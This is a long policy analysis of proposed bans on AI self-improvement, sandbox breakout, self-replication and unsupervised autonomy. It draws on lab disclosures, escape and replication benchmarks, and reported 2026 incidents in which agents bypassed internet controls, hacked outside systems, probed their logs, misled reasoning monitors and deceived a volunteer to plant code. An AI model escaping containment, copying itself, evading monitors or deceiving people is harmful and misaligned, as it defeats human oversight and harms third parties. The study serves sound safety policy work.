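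*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, found no disclosed system at the last stage, where a system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

The word "self-improvement" can refer to several stages. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, list seven ways in which people use it. The mildest is ordinary training, in which a model adjusts its internal numbers to fit data. Others include models that generate their own training examples and models that score their own answers, both of which are already standard at the frontier. A ban on self-improvement that doesn't define the term, such as Casar's slogan "Ban RSI", could therefore outlaw the normal way of making any modern AI system.

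Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, proposes a simpler division between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, which the essay says no technology has ever done. Everything above the last row of the table is weak recursion. The essay supports laws against strong recursion but opposes banning weak recursion, which it describes as the normal way technologies advance.

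### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on its own research. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit entire files. According to Hindustan Times, Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the company's new code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Goldstein reports that the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier.

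Those figures count code, and a company can write eight times as much code without building its next model eight times as fast. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* explains that when Anthropic asked Claude to rewrite AI training programs to run faster, the speedup rose from 3 times in mid-2025 to 52 times. Goldstein misreads this to mean that Claude's own code runs 52 times faster, which would be a far more dramatic result than a score on one narrow task.

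The share of work that AI directs is a better guide to where Anthropic stands in the table. By August, Anthropic's model led 26% of the company's internal research and development tasks, according to National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*. Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development adds that people supervised this work and that the company's own models made the ratings. Outsiders cannot easily compare the figure with those of other companies. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by the laboratories on how much research they automate, how much compute they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much their models improve because of ideas from AI.

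None of these numbers measures how much faster the models are improving. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for that, which the company reaches when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point. Rodriguez says the company then invited METR to examine the claim. The finding of no sustained doubling held for about three months.

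METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the rate of progress had roughly doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI, a share that METR considers very uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

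Anthropic then changed its position, telling investors in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company said it had based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was unsure. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

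There are good reasons to treat the doubling with caution:

- **Measurement:** The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Infobae reports that METR also thought progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better by comparison.
- **Computing power:** METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The Hyperdimensional essay replies that laboratories also use compute to run their models, and that they have greatly increased this since the earlier period. AI agents doing research depend on exactly this kind of compute.
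- **Secrecy:** Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, conceded that this makes the work harder to check but said that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).
- **Staff opinion:** Employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

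The estimates have nevertheless risen each time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi lists at least 1.5 times in the documentation for one Claude model, about 1.7 in the documentation for the next and 1.9 in METR's assessment, all within about six weeks. Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher than the previous one because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. A regulator who looked only at released models would therefore have underestimated the acceleration.

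The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found people still controlled the research, which may be the most important finding for anyone drafting a ban. METR also found that most of the acceleration came from using AI as an assistant, although it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. If the estimate is right, a company can double its pace without coming near unaided succession. A law that forbids only what is in the last row of the table would have allowed all of that acceleration, even though speed is the main reason for wanting a ban.

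It is also unclear how long the last row will stay empty. Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, gives a 60% chance that some AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Zittrain distrusts all firm timetables, though he accepts that some of the boldest predictions of 10 or 15 years ago have come true.

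### One night's work under three definitions

Suppose a team at an AI company has AI agents run 200 experiments overnight on ways of training the next model. In the morning, a researcher reads the results and approves the next training recipe (the data, methods and settings for a training run). The agents did most of the work, but a person decided what to do with the results.

*A Narrow Path* would forbid this because it bars AI systems from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs" (quoted in starship006, 2024). The plan still allows an AI system to write trivial functions or correct typing errors. Two hundred experiments in one night clearly go beyond that, and the morning approval makes no difference because the rule concerns what the AI contributes.

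Under the British draft, the answer depends on whether the night's work contains a "material stage" that nobody approved. The recipe causes no difficulty, because a person approves it before the company uses it. The overnight experiments are harder to judge. If the researcher wrote out all 200 in the evening, a person specified the designs in advance. But if the agents used the first hundred results to choose the second hundred, they were shaping the research while everybody was asleep. A defence lawyer would call the whole night one stage, approved in the evening. A prosecutor might say that a new stage began when the agents switched to a different line of enquiry.

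A ban on fully autonomous self-improvement would permit the arrangement because a person remains in the loop. It would also permit nearly everything else, including a system in which the researcher approved every recipe without reading it, unless the law required genuine approval.

Small changes to the example show how far apart the definitions are.

| What happens | Ban on a "major role" | British draft | Ban on full autonomy |
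|---|---|---|---|
| A person designs all 200 experiments and the agents run them | Probably unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| The agents choose experiments as they go and a person approves the recipe | Unlawful | Depends on what counts as a material stage | Lawful |
| The agents also choose the recipe and start training | Unlawful | Almost certainly unlawful | Unlawful, unless setting the original goal counts as human involvement |

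The British test draws the finest distinctions between cases, but it also depends the most on how courts read a single phrase, "material stage". If a court treated every experiment as a material stage, a researcher spending three minutes on each would need ten hours to approve one night's work, and most of the advantage of automation would disappear. The test would hardly differ from a ban on full autonomy if a court treated a whole month as one stage. The regulations under the bill could settle this by limiting how much compute or time agents may use before a person has to review the work.

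### Whether a "major role" is too strict or too weak

starship006, the critic who thought that *A Narrow Path* should drop this condition, was mainly objecting to the phrase "major role". The plan hopes to prevent an intelligence explosion that nobody can manage and to stop determined people from using AI to get around other limits. starship006 considered the first danger controversial and thought that other measures would deal better with the second. The complaint that the condition would be either too strict or too weak comes from the difficulty of telling a major role from a minor one.

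The critic takes examples from ordinary programming. Developers often write a short program that tries different training settings and keeps the best. Its whole purpose is to improve an AI system, yet starship006 would call it trivial. Many programmers also have an AI assistant draft a function, which they then edit. They could have written it themselves more slowly, and it's unclear how much time the assistant has to save before its role becomes major. Laboratories would have strong reason to exploit this uncertainty because the rule interferes with their main business.

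ControlAI replied that the rule covers only "found systems." This specifies which systems the rule applies to, but it doesn't answer the critic's question about how much those systems may do.

Since 2024, the criticism that the boundary is blurred has become weaker, while the criticism that the condition demands too much has become stronger. The boundary is still blurred, but the leading companies are no longer near it. Claude writes four-fifths of Anthropic's code and leads a quarter of its research tasks, so its role is clearly not minor. A court could conclude this without deciding how to treat a programmer who accepts one suggested function. But complying with the condition would now require companies to give up a way of working that they rely on, whereas in 2024 it would mostly have stopped them from adopting it.

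starship006 preferred plans that cost developers less, built around control evaluations. These test whether a company's safeguards would hold even if the model were trying to get around them. Such tests are useful, but they don't slow the loop. A company could pass them with every model and still have less time for the next round of tests.

### What AI researchers think of a red line

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to talk about automated AI research, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

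Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would make other dangers worse, because faster research would improve all of the models' abilities, including the harmful ones. Participants from AI companies mostly thought the path to automation was clear, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Despite their concern about the risk, participants did not agree on a red line for autonomous research.

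The overnight example also has the specification problem these researchers described, in which a more exact threshold tracks the danger less closely. "No more than 50 experiments without approval" is precise, but one well-chosen experiment may advance a model more than 50 poor ones.

Participants also worried about enforcement and timing. One researcher at a frontier company called getting people to prove that they were following such rules "a nightmare". Another argued that setting the line early would hold back useful work, but setting it late would make it useless. A third thought AI might automate research without much consequence, in which case a ban would have prevented progress for nothing. People do remain in charge so far, which fits that view, but a doubling of the pace is hard to call inconsequential.

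Almost all of the participants favoured transparency, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research they have automated. Many also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best research systems for internal use. The paper's summary puts the number at 17 of the 25 participants, but a more detailed count puts it at half of the 20 who gave a clear answer. Reporting requirements would help because outsiders will otherwise learn little about the most capable systems if these are never sold.

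The sample is small and far from random. Some participants came through personal recommendations, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. A single researcher devised the categories for sorting the answers, and the interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured. The interviews are more useful as a collection of arguments than as a measure of how many AI researchers would support a ban today.

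### Whether AI systems would want to improve themselves

A ban would matter less if capable AI systems had reasons not to improve AI systems. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that they might. The usual argument for fearing advanced AI is that a more capable system with different goals could push people aside to pursue them. Salib observes that the same reasoning applies when one AI system builds another. In his example, an AI system that makes paper clips creates a more powerful one to collect steel, and the second system starts to dismantle the hardware its creator runs on. He uses words such as "fear" and "want" as metaphors for how a system with goals would behave.

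Copying the goal into the new system would not remove the danger. If each system gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two become competitors. Training can also produce a slightly different goal than intended, so a system trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal. A better successor might find casting more efficient and come to value that instead, which the original would count as a failure.

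Salib argues that whether a system would refuse to improve itself depends on the order in which three abilities appear: recognising the danger, improving AI, and aligning a more capable system with one's own goals. He expects them in that order because he thinks each is harder than the one before. Ordinary people can understand the danger, only a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off when AI systems reach roughly human ability, at least if the systems could decide.

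The argument is weakest on that condition, because companies currently decide to build the next model and assign research to AI systems without asking what the systems would prefer. METR found acceleration where Salib predicted a plateau, but this doesn't refute him because people were making the decisions. A bigger problem for his theory is that language models could already explain the danger in 2024, as he notes, and their successors still do AI research when told to. He could answer that today's systems don't have goals they would protect in this way, but then his argument gives no reason to expect protection now, while people are using these systems to speed up the loop.

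Salib excludes from his argument the case where people improve AI using narrow AI tools that have no awareness of their own situation. He calls this a serious danger that deserves close scrutiny. Today's research agents are much broader than those tools, but companies use them in much the same way. A property ban therefore has to apply to the people who assign the work. A rule that covered only systems that improve themselves on their own initiative would miss nearly all the work companies now do with AI to improve AI.

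If Salib is right about more capable systems, automated research carries another risk. He suggests that systems trying to prevent a more powerful successor might corrupt researchers' data, add errors to their code or produce false results that lead nowhere. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents already have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. They worry that someone could compromise an agent and subtly influence later systems, but an agent with its own reasons for interfering would have the same access.

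### Keeping people in the research

Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, accept that fully autonomous self-improvement is dangerous and propose "co-improvement" instead. Developers would train and test AI systems specifically for their ability to do research with people. People and AI systems would choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors together, so that people could steer the work at every step. Weston and Foerster expect this to be safer and faster than removing people from the research, because people and AI systems are currently good at different things.

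Their paper argues for a position and reports no experiment comparing the two approaches. METR's findings give some support to the claim about speed, since Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while its researchers were using AI mainly as an assistant. The findings give less support to the claim about safety, because if joint research can double the pace of development, it can also reduce the time for testing, even with a person present at every step.

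The arrangement may also be hard to maintain. As AI systems improve, companies lose more and more time waiting for people. One professor told Field and colleagues that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would do whatever they could to remove people. Companies would be under the most pressure to abandon a voluntary commitment to joint research when human judgement mattered most. A legal requirement for human approval, like the one in the British draft, could protect joint research from this pressure if the approval were genuine.

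Such a rule would not resolve a deeper disagreement about whether to build superintelligence. Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to lead to a superintelligent system that can improve itself. They see human participation as a way to guide the process to a good result, whereas *A Narrow Path* is meant to prevent such a system from being built for at least twenty years. Its first condition would make their programme unlawful from the start, because an AI system that helps choose the problems and design the experiments plainly has a major role.

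### Proposals from 2026 to limit the loop

The Hyperdimensional essay offers the narrowest proposal. It would forbid companies to let AI control the development of its successors unless humans have real oversight in practice. Weak recursion would remain lawful, but the largest companies would have to place outside evaluators in their development teams, disclose worrying incidents and undergo audits. The essay argues that a broader ban would hurt safety research, because every frontier company relies on AI to monitor agents, strengthen security and study how models work. This is a serious drawback of a broader ban, though an exemption for safety research could reduce it. The essay's proposal does not address acceleration that happens under genuine human control.

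Yoshua Bengio, who received the Turing Award for his work on the methods behind modern AI, objects to the kind of system that companies are using. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, he calls it absurd to race to have untrustworthy models design their successors. His alternative, Scientist AI, is built to make honest predictions, and he believes developers could extend it into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. On this view, the acceptability of the overnight experiments depends on whether anyone has good reason to trust the agents. Critics reply that the guarantees may be weaker in practice and that the design may arrive too late to matter.

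The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that brings together technologists and policymakers, is working on thresholds. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. Thresholds would fit the table of stages better than a single ban, because a company could face stricter duties as it handed over more of its research to AI. But the institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* acknowledges that people who agree on the need for new oversight have not agreed on its form.

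In June, Anthropic also announced measures that make Claude less effective at helping customers develop frontier language models, such as by building the systems that train them. Willison (2026) highlighted a report that users might never know when this was happening. He also quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who argued that a company that wants everyone to slow down, and has the best model, should make sure its own organisation cannot use it. Howard's objection is sound, because restricting only customers slows down competitors while the company continues to use its own AI to improve AI.

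Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply to the developer itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already follows a shorter version of the rule. When it finishes training a model that pushes the frontier forward, it waits 14 days before using that model to help develop later ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it. He compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

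If every model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, a chain of models could go through only about four generations a year, however fast the research became. A 60-day wait would allow about six generations, and Anthropic's 14 days would allow about 26. The longer waits would also guarantee some time for testing, which a ban on full autonomy would not.

The rule would also be easier to apply than a test of who controls the research. For the overnight experiments, an inspector would only need to know when the company finished training the model behind the agents and when it first used that model for research, without deciding whether the model's role was major or whether a stage was material. But the rule would not limit how much each generation improves, and the previous model could continue its research during the wait. The exemption for safety work could become a loophole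 because, as the Hyperdimensional essay notes, research on alignment and on how models work can also make them more capable. The law would also have to define "new model", since a company that updated the same model every week could claim that it never had a new one.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei worries at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who would regulate it. He also expects that rules for the largest laboratories would let them shape the law and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. A fixed waiting period gives officials less room for abuse than a standard such as "major role", which someone has to interpret in each case. The agency's power to extend the wait would restore some of that discretion, so the law would need to state what evidence justifies an extension and how long it can last.

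## Banning systems that can break out or copy themselves

A company can comply with a ban on automated research by using its models for something else. Breakout from a controlled environment is harder to ban because it depends on the environment as well as the model. The same model may escape from a badly configured machine but not from a well-built one. A ban on the ability to break out, like the second condition in *A Narrow Path*, therefore needs to specify the test environment. If the ban covers only the act of breaking out, it doesn't need to specify one, and a developer can comply by putting stronger barriers around the same model.

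### How the environment changes the result

Developers often run AI agents inside a container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 18 escape tasks, each built around a known weakness that the researchers had deliberately added. The model could type commands inside the container and was told to get out. It succeeded if it read a secret file on the machine outside. That machine was also virtual, so a second barrier still separated a successful model from any real system.

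The leading models usually escaped when the weakness was a common configuration mistake, the kind a security professional could exploit in under half an hour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle of the five difficulty levels and never succeeded at the two hardest. Soon afterwards the team tested Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every task at least once in five attempts. Part of the improvement may come from a higher limit on tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), which was 100 million per attempt for the newer models and 2.5 million for the older ones.

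A legal reference environment would therefore have to specify much more than the software:

- **Budget and attempts:** Success rose steadily as the researchers allowed more tokens. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so a model that fails five times might still succeed for somebody willing to pay for a thousand tries.
- **Hints:** When the researchers told Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for, its success on hard tasks roughly doubled.
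- **Willingness:** GPT-5.2 scored 27% overall, against 50% for the older GPT-5. It stopped trying before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures, so the low score may partly reflect reluctance.
- **Damage:** All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures ended with the model crashing its own test environment. Marchand and colleagues counted these as failures because a crash would attract attention and stop the agent. A statute would have to say whether wrecking a container counts as getting out of it.

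Models also found four ways out that the researchers had not planned. A government that certified a test environment would face the same problem, and a developer whose model escaped could argue that it had exposed a fault in the test. The environment would also go out of date. The benchmark contains only known weaknesses, so a model that passes might still find a new one.

The number of models the ban covers would depend largely on the test environment. If the law used an ordinary container with common setup mistakes, it would prohibit leading models from 2025. If it used a virtual machine with no known weaknesses, it might prohibit none of the models in the study, though the study did not test escapes from a virtual machine. The British National Cyber Security Centre already recommends this stronger isolation as a minimum, so it would be a reasonable legal standard.

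### The self-replication studies of 2024 and 2025

Two studies from Fudan University in Shanghai show that whether an AI system counts as self-replicating depends heavily on the definition. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, from December 2024, defines self-replication as creating a separate AI that has the same functions as the original and keeps running. The researchers tested two publicly downloadable models ten times each. Alibaba's model succeeded nine times and Meta's five.

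The set-up supplied most of what a real escape would require. The researchers told each system to replicate itself on the same machine, which had enough hardware to run two copies. They gave it a command line and started it in a folder that held its own code and weights, the numbers that training had produced. The system's job was much like installing software. It had to work out which programs to start and fix problems along the way, and in one failed trial it shut down its own model while trying to clear a fault.

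The March 2025 study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, required the copy to run on a "target device which it has access to". The researchers tested 32 systems, again ten times each, and 11 succeeded at least once. The two best succeeded in 70% of trials. One model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in 30%.

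Each system had to log in to a service that provided a second container, transfer its files, find and install missing software, and start the copy. The researchers supplied the login details, the container, the weights and the code. No system had to break into a computer, pay for one or avoid detection. The studies therefore support the claim that these systems could copy themselves in the literal sense, but are weak evidence that the copies could have survived outside a laboratory.

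The second study also raises a problem for property bans in general. Models that scored higher on a broad test of ability tended to replicate more successfully, with a correlation of about 0.69 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Replication requires planning, programming and persistence in fixing errors, all of which customers want. A ban on the ability to replicate could therefore come close to limiting general capability, even though the drafters meant to leave other AI development alone.

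### RepliBench and the step from copying to breaking in

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a benchmark called RepliBench to cover the parts of self-replication that the Fudan set-ups supplied. It tests whether a model can obtain weights and computing power, install a copy and keep it running. Tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company.

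On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. They were better at getting money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running.

These tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and an escaping system would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. If a system had a 60% chance of completing each of four steps, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. In December 2025, AISI considered success in real conditions unlikely. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself or would try to without instructions.

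Five months later, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Their agents had to break into another computer and then install a working AI system on it. The success rate of Anthropic's Opus models rose from 6% for the May 2025 release to 81% for the February 2026 release. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, succeeded 33% of the time. In one demonstration, a copy of that model broke into a second machine and installed itself there, and the chain of copies spread across Canada, the United States, Finland and India in under three hours.

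The targets were easy, with one weakness each and no defences, and the researchers told the agents what to do. The percentages also leave out runs in which a model refused. Another of Alibaba's models succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs where it cooperated, or 19%, but that is only 7% of the 124 runs the researchers started. A regulator would have to decide whether to include refusals. They offer little protection in a model that anyone can download because, as AISI notes, users can cheaply remove them.

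In the tests behind the 81% figure, Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so it installed one of Alibaba's models instead. This is not self-replication under the Fudan definition, because the installed model is a different system. A ban that used that definition literally would not cover an agent that spreads somebody else's model, even though this could be just as hard to stop.

Anthropic and OpenAI have relaxed their own rules on self-replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then as a checkpoint, and since 2026 has left it out of the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. A legal ban would restore a limit that both companies dropped while their models were getting better at replicating themselves.

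### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face is the clearest case of a breakout outside a deliberate escape test, because the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they also compromised parts of the company's research systems. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main model involved was an unreleased internal one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials from a security monitoring tool.

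The number of agents mattered as well as their skill. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, OpenAI had intended to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they found a shared channel, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed. A test with one agent and a solvable task might have missed the behaviour, so a reference environment would also have to specify how many agents run at once and what they can share.

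Anthropic's models had no such barrier to get past. The company had told them they were offline, but their internet connection was open by mistake. Anthropic has since found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search missed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. It now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

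AISI had an incident of its own in July. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and found that agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 runs, about 8%. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, well above the average across models. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

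AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access in those runs, and it says that none escaped its test environment. OpenAI points out in its account of the tests that AISI had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. Faulty instructions for some tasks led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports a similar case, in which a testing firm mistakenly gave a Meta model internet access and the model then changed another company's internal systems. Meta denies that this was an escape.

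| Who ran or commissioned the test | Internet access | Did agents get past a limit of their environment? | Effect outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked by controls | Yes | Compromised Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | No, the limit was missing | Entered outside organisations' systems |
| Meta | Open by mistake | No, according to Meta | Changed another company's systems |
| AISI | Open on purpose | No, according to AISI | Tried to plant harmful code and deceive people |

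A ban on breakout in the strict sense would cover only the first row. It would also give a careless developer a defence, because a developer who built no barrier could argue that the model had not broken out. A ban on AI systems entering other people's computers without permission would cover the first three rows, and also the fourth if it included attempts. Drafters who want to prevent the harm seen in 2026 should therefore ban intrusion as well as breakout.

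### What a ban on the ability would now require

A ban on the ability to break out of a poorly configured container would force companies to withdraw models that people already use, as would a ban on self-replication in the Fudan sense. Under the removal rule in the Sanders and Casar bill, a company could avoid withdrawing the whole model if removal works and the new agency accepts clean test runs as sufficient evidence. MeriTalk reports that the agency would keep monitoring frontier systems throughout their life cycles.

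A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. The models that replicated in the Fudan studies were all of the downloadable kind. A government could punish companies for hosting or selling them, but private copies would remain. The ban could work for future models if testers found the ability to replicate before the developer published the weights.

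Testing is also dangerous. The incidents in the table all occurred during tests of how well models could hack. A ban on the ability would require more of these tests, at more companies, and under official pressure to draw out the most harmful things a model can do. The law would have to impose strict containment on testers too, including government testers.

Despite these drawbacks, there is a serious case for banning the ability. Air and colleagues note that once an agent spreads by itself, people have to disable every copy, so a penalty after the event may come too late. ITWeb adds that an agent which pays for its own computers and replicates would leave no operator to punish. The agents in the July breach did neither, since somebody else owned and paid for every machine they used. But if a law applied only once such an agent appeared, there would be nobody to enforce it against.

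Containment failures in 2026 also favour a ban on the ability itself. Companies with large security budgets left connections open by mistake, and OpenAI's controls failed even when they were in place. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI admits that it missed warning signs in the weeks before the breach, and by late September it had told more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them. AISI says that in several of its own cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on alert people. If these organisations cannot reliably contain their models, we can hardly expect every company that might one day run a similar system to do better.

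### The case for banning only the act

A ban on the act of breaking out or self-copying, but not on the ability, would make the developer or operator liable when a system escapes or enters somebody else's computers. That would push companies to spend money on containment. No model would have to leave the market, so security firms could keep using models that find weaknesses, which defenders need if attackers have similar tools. Because the ability to replicate rises with general ability, this approach would also leave more AI development lawful than a ban on the ability would.

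Much of the necessary containment is ordinary engineering. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. AISI is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, as well as finer controls on internet access. Its existing monitoring detected the July activity only after the agents had acted, though staff then stopped the runs within an hour. A law could require such measures directly. A company would then break the law by running a dangerous test on an open connection, even if the model did nothing wrong.

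Liability works best if the prosecutor doesn't have to prove what the company or the model intended. Anthropic's change of explanation shows that even a developer can be unsure why its model did something. The facts of an intrusion are usually easier to establish. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents that attacked it, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026), and an investigator could use a record like that without determining the agents' reasons.

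But an agent can interfere with the record. ITWeb reports that about one in five of the agents in the OpenAI case looked into ways of tampering with their own logs. In a later test, the Anthropic monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. Investigators would therefore need logs that the agents cannot reach, and victims would need a rule requiring developers to tell them what happened.

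Better models might reduce the need for containment, but they have not removed it. In a simulated version of one hacking test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Anthropic models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply outside the simulation. Even a much lower rate would produce many incidents if companies ran thousands of agents, so containment has to work even when the model behaves badly.

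For models that stay on a company's own servers, banning the act of breaking out or self-copying is a better starting point than banning the ability, because the company controls the environment and can pay for damage if containment fails. That advantage disappears when a developer publishes the weights, because every user then chooses the environment, and the developer cannot repair a weak barrier or switch the model off. A ban on the ability would make the most sense as a condition for publishing a model, with a test that includes breaking into a defended machine and keeping a copy running there. Qwen3.6-27B has not been tested this way, and since people can already download it, a poor result would come too late to stop its release.

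## Banning autonomous operation without human oversight

An agent that never leaves its environment can still work for days without anyone approving its actions. Proposals to ban this often merge it with a different worry, that nobody can predict what the system will do.

### Unsupervised and unbounded systems

A system operates autonomously if it acts without a person approving its steps, which depends on how people arrange the work. The third condition of *A Narrow Path* concerns a different property, boundedness. A system is unbounded if its developers don't understand it well enough to reliably predict what it will do.

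*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It works through large numbers of sums in the background with nobody watching. It is highly autonomous, yet its developers can say with confidence that it will never send an email or delete a file, because it has no means of doing either. Restricting its tools limits the actions it can take but doesn't guarantee that its sums are correct.

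An agent built on a frontier model, with a command line and a web browser, can be required to get a person's approval before running each command. Its developers still cannot list the commands it will propose or say how it will react to an unfamiliar web page. Approval does not reliably limit what the agent can do, because a single command can install a program that does a thousand further things, and the person sees only the command.

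A ban on unsupervised operation would therefore outlaw the calculator agent and permit the frontier agent, while a ban on unbounded systems would do the reverse.

Autonomy is also much easier to change. Feng and colleagues argue that it is a design decision, separate from how capable an agent is. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a user can switch between approving each action and letting the agent run by pressing two keys. A ban on autonomous operation would therefore apply to how people run a model, and the same model could be lawful or unlawful depending on the mode. An inspector would learn little from examining the model and would need records of how people had run it.

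### What the main proposals would forbid today

Researchers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work to the levels of driving automation that now guide car regulation. Feng and colleagues define five levels for AI agents, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs everything. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or before it takes a consequential action, and an observer can only watch and press an emergency off switch.

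*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much control the software gives the model. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on how the program runs. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue. At the highest level, which the paper calls full autonomy, the model writes and runs new code.

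The same agent can rank high on one of these scales and low on the other. The calculator agent reaches the top level of Feng and colleagues' scale but not of Mitchell and colleagues', because it writes no code. A programming agent that asks before each command is at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale but low on Feng and colleagues'. Legislators banning "the highest level of autonomy" would have to specify whose scale they meant. According to Lassiter and Bent (2026) in *Defining AI Agents*, even the word "agent" has no settled meaning. They divide the concept into five dimensions, only one of which is autonomy. Legislators could avoid the scales by counting how many actions an agent takes in a row without human involvement. *Position* (2025) proposes something similar, calling for regulation based on "autonomous action sequences".

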